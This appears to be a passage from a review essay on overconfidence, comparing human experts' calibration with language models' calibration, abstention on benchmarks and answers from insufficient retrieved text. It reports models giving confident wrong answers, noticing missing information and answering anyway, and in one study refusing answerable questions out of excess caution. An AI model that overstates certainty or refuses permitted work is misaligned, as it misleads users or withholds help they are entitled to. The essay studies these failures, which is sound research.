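Dougherty (2001), however, in *Integration of the Ecological and Error Models of Overconfidence*, found in three experiments that more experience and better learning both reduce people's overconfidence in probability judgments. The results confirmed the predictions of a computer model in which each experience leaves a separate trace in memory, and a judgment depends on how well the question matches all the traces together. With more traces, or more complete ones, the model's answers contain less random variation and are better calibrated.

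Random variation can make someone overconfident. Suppose a doctor's past cases favor neither of two diagnoses, but gaps in memory make one seem 60% likely and the other 40%. The doctor chooses the one that seems more likely and is 60% sure, but is right only half the time. If more experience brings the apparent probabilities to 52% and 48%, overconfidence falls from 10 percentage points to 2.

A doctor who could consult only four cases at a time would not benefit in this way, because a sample of four varies just as much however many cases the doctor remembers. In Dougherty's model, a judgment draws on all the cases in memory at once. Dougherty's model and the naive sampling model therefore differ on how memory works, and the experimental results suggest that each may be right about a different task. Perhaps people can judge a probability from a general sense of familiarity, but have to recall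 actual values one at a time to set the ends of an interval.

### Professionals whose experience did not help

Outside the laboratory, experience often fails to improve even probability judgments. In *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty and Loftus, 2010), 481 American lawyers each named a minimum goal for a case due to go to trial and estimated their chance of achieving it. Once the cases were over, the lawyers proved to have been overconfident, and those with more years of experience were no better calibrated.

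In a realistic simulation, experienced nurses were more confident than students but no more accurate. According to *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, the experienced nurses averaged 80% confidence and were overconfident by 6.6 points, while the students averaged 73% and were underconfident by 1 point. Subtracting overconfidence from confidence shows that both groups were right about 74% of the time.

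McKenzie and colleagues mention a similar result from finance, in which graduate students were more overconfident than undergraduates when they assigned probabilities to six possible ranges for the change in a stock's price. The students didn't choose the ranges, so the graduate students' overconfidence can't have come from producing intervals that were too narrow.

Growing older brings broad experience, but it doesn't seem to improve calibration either. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, asked people to guess the weights of ten people from photographs and to give a probability for each score another participant might have achieved. In the first of their five studies, with 183 adults, older people guessed no more accurately than younger people but were somewhat more certain about others' scores (the correlation between age and certainty was 0.16). This extra certainty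 was not necessarily a mistake, because participants overall were too uncertain about others' scores.

Across the five studies, the link between age and certainty was strongest when people gave probabilities, and it did not appear in their intervals. In *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals*, Hansson found the reverse: older people were more overconfident than younger ones when they produced intervals, but not when they judged probabilities. The sampling view predicts Hansson's result, because short-term memory tends to decline with age while general knowledge accumulates. Because the two sets of studies conflict, it is hard to rely on either.

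### The difference that feedback makes

Prims and Moore argue that experience reduces overconfidence when people get a lot of practice with immediate, clear feedback, citing studies of weather forecasters and bridge players. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow learns within a day or so whether it rained, and can make hundreds of similar forecasts in a year. If it rains after only half of the 70% forecasts, the forecaster can see that they were too high and adjust later ones.

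Few people have such good conditions for learning. Police officers become more confident in their ability to detect lies as they gain experience, but they seldom find out whether they were right. An officer may wait years for a verdict and even then learn little about whether a particular statement was true. Trial lawyers learn how each case ended, but often long after they predicted the outcome, and they have few cases to compare.

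Poor feedback can also distort what people remember. Juslin reports that when people don't see an outcome, they assume it was what they expected and remember it that way. A manager who turns down a job applicant never sees how that person would have performed, but may remember the decision as another correct rejection. After twenty years, the manager will have a large number of cases to draw on, but many will only reflect what the manager already believed.

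Feedback on intervals is harder to learn from. Someone who gave a 90% interval can reasonably call one miss bad luck, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that nobody can judge calibration without checking many intervals. But for people as overconfident as most of these participants, ten scored intervals would usually be enough to show that something was wrong. If someone's 90% intervals contain the true value only 50% of the time, the chance that at least nine of the first ten contain it is about 1%.

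Most people never receive such a score, but weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right. In the 1977 study that Prims and Moore cite, Murphy and Winkler examined forecasters' temperature ranges as well as their probabilities of rain or snow, and found that the ranges were close to well calibrated. Experts can therefore avoid overconfidence in intervals too, and prompt feedback is a likely reason.

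### Asking the question differently

Researchers can also raise coverage without teaching people anything about the subject. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked for the two ends of an interval separately. For an 80% interval, a person names one value that they are 90% sure is too low and another that they are 90% sure is too high. This method raised coverage in the experiment cited by Dorst and Mandelkern. One possible reason is that each question prompts a separate search of memory, so the person considers more cases.

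Haran, Moore and Morewedge went further in 2010 by making people consider every possible value. Haran, in *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, explains the method, which works as follows:

1. The researcher divides the whole range of possible values into intervals.
2. The person gives the probability that the true value lies in each one.
3. The probabilities have to add up to 100%.
4. The researcher combines neighboring intervals to get a range for any level of confidence.

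Suppose someone is forecasting a city's high temperature a month from now. They give a 4% chance to anything below 40°F, 20% to the 40s, 45% to the 50s, 25% to the 60s and 6% to 70°F or above. The three middle probabilities add to 90%, so the person's 90% interval is 40–69°F. They had to think about the extremes before giving them a low probability, and they never had to produce an interval themselves.

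In one experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the temperature in three ways. Intervals from the full-range method contained the true temperature significantly more often than those produced by asking for a 90% interval directly or for its two ends separately. The advantage persisted when the researchers changed the number of intervals and the range they spanned. Haran reports that earlier methods had reduced overconfidence only modestly, and that people returned to their old habits when they resumed producing intervals in the usual way.

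People who had used the full-range method once sometimes gave better-calibrated intervals afterwards, even on an unrelated question. In one experiment, Haran varied how long participants could look at a set of values before estimating. Their later intervals improved only if they had seen the values for a moderate time. Participants who had seen them for a very long time already knew the distribution, and those who had seen them very briefly learned most of what they knew from the list of possible ranges. Haran suggests that the method works by creating a conflict between the few values people remember and the much wider range in front of them.

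The list itself may also improve coverage without people making better use of what they know. A list that runs from below 40°F to above 70°F shows people roughly which temperatures the researcher considers plausible. Someone who has no idea of the temperature may also spread the probabilities fairly evenly over the list, which produces a wide interval without much thought.

Hu and Simmons (2023) argued that confounds made the earlier experiments hard to interpret, and ran ten studies designed to avoid them. Participants predicted things such as the results of sports games, then expressed their confidence through ratings, probabilities or bets. Those who first assigned probabilities to all the possible outcomes usually became more overconfident, apparently because the exercise reinforced what they already believed. The studies measured confidence in predictions rather than how often intervals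 contained the true value, so the method may still produce better intervals, but it does not seem to make people less confident in general.

### Which kinds of knowledge help

Among the experts in the interval studies that McKenzie and colleagues review, a group of auditors came closest to good calibration. In a 1982 study, Tomassini and colleagues asked them to estimate company account balances. Their 98% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. The auditors received detailed training in probability distributions before answering, and they could revise their answers after talking to the researchers.

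Without a comparison group of untrained auditors or novices, we can't tell how much of this was due to the training. But the training is a plausible cause, because the professionals in advertising, oil and money management also knew their subjects well, and their intervals contained the true value only about half the time. Although the training taught the auditors nothing new about account balances, it may have taught them how far a true value can lie from a best guess and how wide a 98% interval has to be.

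More experience can reduce overconfidence in probability judgments, provided people remember their cases accurately and soon find out when they were wrong. When people produce intervals without help or regular feedback, knowing more about the subject mainly reduces their errors and sometimes narrows their intervals, but the intervals contain the true value little or no more often. Knowing how much a quantity varies is more promising, but people seem to need training, prompt feedback or a question that draws their attention to extreme values before they use that knowledge.

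## Whether larger models know their limits better or are only right more often

The experts McKenzie and colleagues tested made smaller errors than novices but were nearly as overconfident. Language models allow a similar comparison because developers often release a family of models in several sizes, and the larger ones store more knowledge. If the larger models are better calibrated when given only the question, they may be better at assigning low confidence to answers they are likely to get wrong. They may also be just as confident as the smaller models but right more often.

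### Evidence that calibration improves with size

The best-known evidence that scale improves calibration comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, none of them trained further after pretraining. The models answered multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each letter. Calibration improved with size, and the largest model was very well calibrated.

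The result depended on the format. The questions listed all the options, so the model only had to divide its probability among them. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model was biased against choosing it. Comparing given answers seems easier than recognizing that none of them is right, which is closer to admitting ignorance.

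Kadavath and colleagues also had models answer questions in their own words and then judge whether the answer was true. Larger models were better judges in almost every case. On questions with short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped. This gave the model more evidence but no more stored knowledge.

In another experiment, models were trained to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks the models were often badly calibrated, mostly because they were underconfident. For example, their predictions were consistently low when the task was to supply the last word of a passage. Larger models did better on unfamiliar tasks but still had this problem.

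Those models are small and old by current standards. A newer test, *BAS* (2026), compares twelve models and reports that the larger and more accurate ones tend to give more reliable confidence figures, although several don't fit the trend. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models, with known sizes from 7 to 123 billion parameters. They mainly examined whether confidence stays the same when someone rewords the instructions or the answer, and whether it changes when the answer's meaning changes. Larger models did slightly better on these measures, but not consistently. Ordinary calibration error also tended to improve with size, but less than in earlier work, which had often looked at only one or two ways of estimating confidence.

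In the same study, the models' average calibration error was 0.15 on the easiest of the four question sets and 0.61 on the hardest. Accuracy was nearly 50 percentage points lower on the hardest set, so the error rose by about as much as accuracy fell. If the models were overconfident on both sets, their stated confidence must have been almost as high on the hardest set as on the easiest.

### How calibration error can fall without any gain in self-knowledge

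Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer. A small version gets half of its answers right, so its calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A larger version also reports 90% but gets 80% right, so its error is 0.1. Calibration error has fallen by three quarters, but neither version's confidence helps identify which answers are wrong.

The Brier score doesn't expose the problem either. It falls from 0.41 to 0.17, mostly because the larger model is right more often. A measure that does expose it is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one right and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half:

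$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\,P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Both versions of the model score 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The larger model's good calibration will also disappear on harder questions. If it gets only half of them right and its stated confidence stays at 90%, the gap between confidence and accuracy returns to 0.4.

Something close to this happens in small models. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on school science questions and on questions designed to trigger common misconceptions. Each model gave a confidence figure with its answer, and the median figure was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Shen concludes that calibration improves with size because accuracy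 rises towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models are more cautious.

These are the science results for the Qwen2.5 family:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34% | 0.50 | 83% | 0.52 |
| 1.5 billion | 67% | 0.21 | 88% | 0.49 |
| 3 billion | 75% | 0.23 | 98% | 0.55 |
| 7 billion | 88% | 0.04 | 92% | 0.58 |
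| 14 billion | 92% | 0.02 | 94% | 0.66 |

The fourth column adds expected calibration error to accuracy. Average confidence can't be higher than that sum, because the calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 58 points and calibration error fell by 47.

The last column also shows some gain in self-knowledge. The smallest Qwen2.5 model's confidence hardly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, while the largest model's did so modestly well. On the misconception questions, the AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.63. But the three Llama models in the study showed almost no such gain on either test. The largest Gemma model got 89% of the science questions right, with a calibration error of only 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.51, so using its confidence to find its mistakes would have worked about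 as well as picking answers at random.

Shen also showed that calibration can be repaired without new knowledge. Shen used 200 questions with known answers to fit a simple formula that converts each model's stated confidence into a more realistic figure. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, this reduced the calibration error on the science questions from 0.50 to 0.02, matching the uncorrected score of a model 28 times its size. The small model had been sure of nearly every answer, and the formula lowered its confidence to about one in three for nearly all of them. Its AUROC stayed at 0.52, because the formula keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

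The study can't establish what happens in the largest models. Shen tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, ran compressed versions of them on a laptop, and used only multiple-choice tests. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, has 3 trillion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest model in the study. In the chemistry comparison by Zhang and colleagues, some large models stated moderate confidence but others were nearly certain throughout, so the pattern isn't confined to small models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, also reports that their confidence exceeds their accuracy on average.

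Greater accuracy doesn't always narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) covers models that answer questions about medical images. In 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, calibration improved in eight and worsened in seven, though the larger models tended to be more accurate. The gap remained large at every size. Where accuracy rose and the gap didn't shrink, confidence must have risen too.

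### Small models that are already calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that small models can be reasonably well calibrated on at least one measure, which suggests that calibration does not require a lot of stored knowledge. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, factual questions and mathematics. They measured confidence by how much 50 repeated answers to each question agreed, counting answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as identical.

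Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated on nearly every test when they answered without reasoning first. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A small model's 50 answers to a difficult question tend to vary, so its confidence is appropriately low. A larger model gives the same answer more often and is right more often. Size improved the refinement component of the Brier score, while there was little miscalibration to remove.

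Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which penalizes overconfident predictions. This penalty should correct overconfidence in small models as well as large ones, provided that the model can predict from the question which answers it is likely to give. It usually can't when the answer requires a long calculation, and models that reasoned before answering were indeed badly calibrated on mathematics.

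This differs from Kadavath and colleagues' finding that calibration improves with size, but the two studies measured calibration with different answer formats. Choosing a lettered option requires a model to handle an unusual format, which small models may do poorly. Answering in a few words is closer to continuing ordinary text.

The models that had also gone through post-training were often overconfident. Among these, the more accurate ones had lower calibration errors, but mainly because higher accuracy limits how large an overconfident model's error can be. A model that gives the same answer all 50 times has a confidence of 100%, so its calibration error is 1 minus its accuracy, which is the highest error an overconfident model can have. This maximum falls from 0.4 at 60% accuracy to 0.1 at 90%. Nakkiran and colleagues found little connection between accuracy and calibration beyond the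 effect of this limit.

### Scaling laws for uncertainty

A scaling law is a formula relating a property of a model to its size or amount of training data. Researchers have fitted such laws to two kinds of model uncertainty, but neither is a model's confidence in an answer.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied long passages of generated text. They compared how surprising a model finds its own writing, on average, with how surprising it finds human writing. Surprise here is the logarithmic penalty that pretraining uses, and its average over the model's own text is the entropy. The calibration error is the difference between the two averages:

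$$\text{error}=\Bigl|\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{own text}}[-\log \hat p\,]}_{\text{entropy}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[-\log \hat p\,]}_{\text{log loss}}\Bigr|$$

In models that had only been pretrained, the entropy was too high and rose as the text grew longer. A model occasionally produces an odd word and has to continue from it, so the text becomes less and less like its training data. The researchers fitted the error to a power of model size in four families of models with up to about 70 billion parameters. For encyclopedia articles and stories, the exponent was around −0.05, so a model ten times larger has an error only 11% smaller. For computer code, it was around −0.3, so the same increase in size cuts the error by about half.

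Their explanation uses the same statistic as the proof by Kalai and Vempala, the share of items that appear exactly once in the training data. If the frequency of the *k*-th most common item is proportional to 1/*k*^α, the chance of producing an item seen once shrinks with the amount of data *m* as

$$m^{\,1/\alpha-1}$$

For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so more data keeps bringing in new rare items and the exponent is close to zero. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3. The theory predicts an exponent of −0.10 for the stories, and at that rate, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

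Entropy that is too high is a form of underconfidence, so this result is not a scaling law for overconfidence. The excess entropy leads to incoherent writing, not false certainty about a birthday. A model could have this fault and still be perfectly calibrated on short factual questions, as the models tested by Nakkiran and colleagues nearly were.

The other law concerns disagreement between models of the same size. When they predict different next tokens, the disagreement is a sign that some of them are wrong, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) separates the two kinds of error by pooling the models' predictions. The improvement from pooling reflects the errors that the models don't share, and the remaining error is common to them all.

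Both the disagreement between models and the error they share shrink as models grow, but the shared error shrinks faster. In the Qwen family, the fitted exponents imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 24% and shared error by 47%. Disagreement between large models should therefore reveal a larger share of their remaining mistakes, at least in predicting the next token. But measuring disagreement means comparing separately trained models, so making a single model larger doesn't provide this information. The disagreement was also smaller when models had shared much of their training.

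### A test that lets models decline to answer

A model can also show that it knows its limits by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this built by the company Artificial Analysis. The test has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no search tools or supporting text. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident, and that it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

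Another model then sorts the answers into *c* correct, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, which together make up all *N* questions. The three main scores are:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{N}\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}\qquad \text{index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{N}$$

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gives 30 wrong answers and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. Its index is 40 − 30, or 10, because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds. Answering a question therefore raises the model's expected index only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

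In the 2025 results of the AA-Omniscience test, the most accurate models had high hallucination rates. This rate is the share of questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Grok 4 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the best accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test, reports that among models of known size, the larger ones tended to be more accurate but not always more reliable. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored better on the test's index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

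### What has changed since 2025

Leading models now know far more. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest index, 67. The 12-point difference is the percentage of all questions it answers wrongly. It doesn't get 21% of the questions right, and 12 is about 57% of 21, so its hallucination rate is about 57%, give or take a few points for rounding.

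Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. Versions of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top three places on the index, and the third scores 64. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% would beat that score if it got more than about 66% of the questions right, so the two Gemini models' accuracy can be no higher than that.

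| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 1.1 | at most 66% | 4% | 1–4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1.1 | at most 66% | 4% | 1–4 |
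| LFM3-1.7B | 1.1 | at most 67% | 8% | 3–8 |

GPT-5 gave 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12 for Claude Fable 5.2. A model with Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% would give 17. So about 32 of the 37 avoided errors come from knowing more answers, and only about five from abstaining more readily. Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is somewhat higher than that of Claude 4.1 Opus, an earlier model from the same company.

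The two versions of the test differ, so these comparisons across years are rough. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores and probably makes the gain in knowledge look smaller than it is. Training on the published questions doesn't seem to explain the gain, because 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions when the new version came out.

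A subtler problem is that the hallucination rate covers different questions for each model, because it counts only those the model didn't answer correctly. Suppose a weak model gets 40 of 100 questions right, abstains on 40 obscure ones and falls for a common misconception on each of the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%. A stronger model also gets the 40 obscure questions right but falls for the same 20 misconceptions. Its rate is 20/20, or 100%, although it makes the same mistakes and answers twice as many questions correctly.

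Some evidence suggests that stronger models' mistakes are harder to recognize. Kadavath and colleagues had models of every size judge answers from models of every size, and the smaller models' answers were always easier to sort into right and wrong. A fairer comparison would measure how often two models abstain on questions that neither can answer.

Greater knowledge also makes it harder to train a program to estimate a model's confidence. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that such a program needs examples of the model being wrong, which become scarce as models improve. If it is trained only on easy questions, it gives high confidence to everything. To fix this, they damaged a copy of the model so that it became uncertain about easy science questions, trained the confidence estimator on the copy, and then applied it to the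 original. Confidence on hard questions became notably better calibrated. The original model had learned nothing new, so it must already have contained the information about its own uncertainty.

The very low hallucination rates also call for caution, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B can probably answer few of the questions correctly, and it may decline most of the difficult ones. That is safer than guessing, but it doesn't require the model to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. The Gemini 4 models' rates are more impressive if their accuracy is close to the ceiling.

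Larger models are reliably right more often, and that alone explains much of the fall in calibration error. In some model families, the larger models are also modestly better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but in others they aren't. How readily models abstain varies so much between them that training probably affects it more than size does. All of these tests gave the models only a question, so they can't show whether a larger model would notice that a document it was given contains too little evidence to support an answer.

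## What models do when the supplied evidence is too thin

The text a model receives with a question, such as pages from a company's help center or web search results, may lack the answer. The model may fail to detect this, or it may detect it and answer anyway. Sometimes the answer is on a page that a search found but the model never opened. All three failures can produce the same confident wrong answer, so scoring only the final answer doesn't show which one occurred.

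### When a text is sufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define a text as sufficient if it supports a plausible, definitive answer to the question. This definition depends only on the question and the text. If the question is where Bob was born, a text with only his mother's birthplace, New York, is insufficient. Adding that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York makes it sufficient.

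Text can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. For example, an old page that names a company's former chief executive as the current one is sufficient, though its answer is now wrong. Sufficiency also doesn't depend on what the reader already knows, so a knowledgeable model can be right even when the text is insufficient.

To apply the definition to many questions, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each text was sufficient. Its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then gave several models questions from three standard sets, with up to 6,000 tokens of text per question. In one set, Musique, each question requires combining two to four facts, and 55% of the questions came with insufficient text.

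### Retrieved text makes models readier to answer

Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of the questions when given no text and on 52% when given retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

Some fall in abstention is desirable, since the text often contained the answer. But when it didn't, all the models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text may make a model more confident. If so, the effect varies a lot between models. Gemini declined 100% of questions when it had no documents, so it can't have been judging them one by one, and part of its drop may come from how it interpreted those prompts.

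The stronger models of that year, including these three, answered well from sufficient text but often wrongly from insufficient text. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often made errors or abstained even when the text was sufficient. Greater capability therefore helped most when the text was sufficient. The experiment can't show whether the models that answered wrongly had detected that the text was insufficient, because the sufficiency labels describe only the text.

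### Right answers from insufficient text

The models also gave right answers to 35–62% of the questions with insufficient text. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these to stored knowledge. One question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model has to supply the rest from memory. In other cases, the model could answer entirely from memory.

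This supports the view that knowledge can compensate for thin evidence, at least for accuracy. But some of the right answers depended less on knowledge. A guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, and the judge sometimes wrongly labeled the text as insufficient.

Models sometimes answer correctly even when the supplied text is insufficient, so abstaining every time would lose those right answers. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 such questions right, gets 40 wrong and abstains on 20. Abstaining on all 100 would remove the 40 errors but also the 40 right answers.

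Joren and colleagues instead combined two signals to predict whether an answer would be wrong. One was the model's own confidence, *c*. The other was a sufficiency label, *s*, which a smaller model set to 1 if the text was sufficient and 0 if not. They fitted a logistic regression, which has the form

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,c+d\,s)}}$$

where *a*, *b* and *d* are constants fitted to the data. The system abstains when this probability exceeds a threshold, which a hospital might set low and a creative writing tool high.

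Among the questions the models answered, the method raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%. On HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, it beat confidence alone by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when the model answered about 70% of the questions. If the model's confidence had already reflected the gaps in the text, a separate check should have added little. The check added nothing for Gemma 2 on Musique, where the fitted *d* was zero. Gemma got only 18% of those questions right, so its confidence was probably enough to identify most of the errors.

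Training was less successful. When the researchers fine-tuned open models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, the models often answered more questions correctly, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### Medical questions without a right option

In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they added warnings that some clinical details might be missing, but didn't remove any. The models' confidence hardly changed, which the researchers regard as a failure. But accuracy hardly changed either, so a calibrated model's confidence should have stayed about the same.

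In the other, more informative experiment, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so every other option was wrong.

| Model | Original accuracy | Original confidence | Confidence without the right option | Abstained | Wrong with at least 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 69% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 86% | 38% | 43% |
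| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 87% | 37% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 97% | 16% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 100% | 24% | 76% |

GPT-5 abstained less often than the 25% expected from choosing among the four options at random. Yet its confidence fell by 12 points, and it made far fewer high-confidence errors than any other model. The thin evidence seems to have lowered its confidence without usually leading it to abstain. The two small open models became slightly more confident.

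The experiment removed an answer choice but kept the clinical facts. A doctor who recognized the disease would want to choose "none of these" and might hesitate to say that the information was insufficient. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that models tend not to choose "none of the above". The low abstention rates are therefore weak evidence about how models handle incomplete patient records, and they don't show whether a model failed to detect the missing answer or detected it and answered anyway.

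### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

To tell whether a model noticed that information was missing, and not just whether it abstained, researchers can look at what it writes before its answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, on problems that lacked a necessary premise. Several leading models abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of these problems, although they did well on solvable ones.

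The researchers then trained two open models on problems with missing premises and used another model to check their reasoning for signs that they had detected the gap. After training, a version of Qwen3 detected the gap in 77.8% of the problems but abstained on only 63.6%. If it abstained only where it had detected a gap, it still answered almost one in five of the problems where it had detected one. A version of DeepSeek-R1 detected the gap in 64.7% of the problems and abstained on 52.7%.

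Neither model detected every gap, so both failures occurred. Gu and colleagues propose training the model to determine whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it isn't. After this training, the models abstained nearly every time they detected a gap.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on tasks that included school math problems with one quantity removed. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going, and they abstained less reliably than people did. They also showed a larger gap between answering and abstaining than versions of the same models without reasoning training, so more training in problem-solving had apparently made this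 failure worse. A reward that penalized reasoning after the model had identified the missing information improved abstention by 14.7% on average.

*When LLMs Know They Don't*, by Wang, Singh and Wang, found that the internal activations of four models could be used to tell math problems with enough information from those without it, even though models answer the incomplete ones confidently. Researchers can read this information from the activations, but that doesn't prove the models use it.

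### One added sentence

A simpler test is to tell models not to fill gaps in the evidence and see whether they comply. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models short reference texts and three-part questions, with the text covering one, two or all three parts. For example, a student might ask an admissions assistant whether a foreign degree qualifies, what English score is required and whether a 70% average is enough, when the text covers only the first two.

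By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the parts that the text didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. These rates include true claims from memory, so they aren't error rates. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the text and to say when it didn't cover something. The rates fell to 0% and 6%. The added sentence didn't change the models' knowledge or evidence, so they must have already been able to recognize most of the gaps.

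The models still overstated some answers. For example, if most programs in the material required a score of 6.5, a model might reply that the required score is 6.5. A stricter judge found unsupported additions of this kind in 17% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's. The study used only 30 cases, all written by one person. On the default answers, whether the two models differed in overall accuracy depended on which judge was used.

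*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) likewise attributes the failure to a habit of committing to an answer, because reminding a model that it may abstain brings out a judgment it has already made. But *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that telling small models to abstain worked well when the answer was missing from the text, but not when a plausible wrong answer had replaced the right one. A text with a wrong answer is still sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so a model that checks only for gaps will accept it.

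The instruction to answer only from the context can also make a model too cautious. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model got 83.7% of a set of questions right with no text. When given that instruction and three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered correctly without any text but replied "Not enough information" when retrieval had missed the relevant page. *MuninAI* (2026) similarly reports that models treated a failed search as evidence that they couldn't answer. Here the supplied text kept models from using stored knowledge to make up for thin evidence.

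### More data about a bad day

More supplied evidence doesn't necessarily lead to better-supported claims. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used phone and wearable data from three groups of American college students. They picked days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was well below that student's usual level, and asked three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5-nano) to explain why.

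For each day, the models received three amounts of evidence:

- Activity, sleep and mood over three days.
- The same data plus signals such as phone use, calls and conversation.
- All of this plus context such as location, term dates or assignment deadlines.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each of the 14,922 explanations against 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it named a cause that the data didn't support. The score is the share of questions answered yes. Without an instruction to stay within the data, the models averaged 0.14–0.17 across the three datasets, or slightly more than two problems per explanation.

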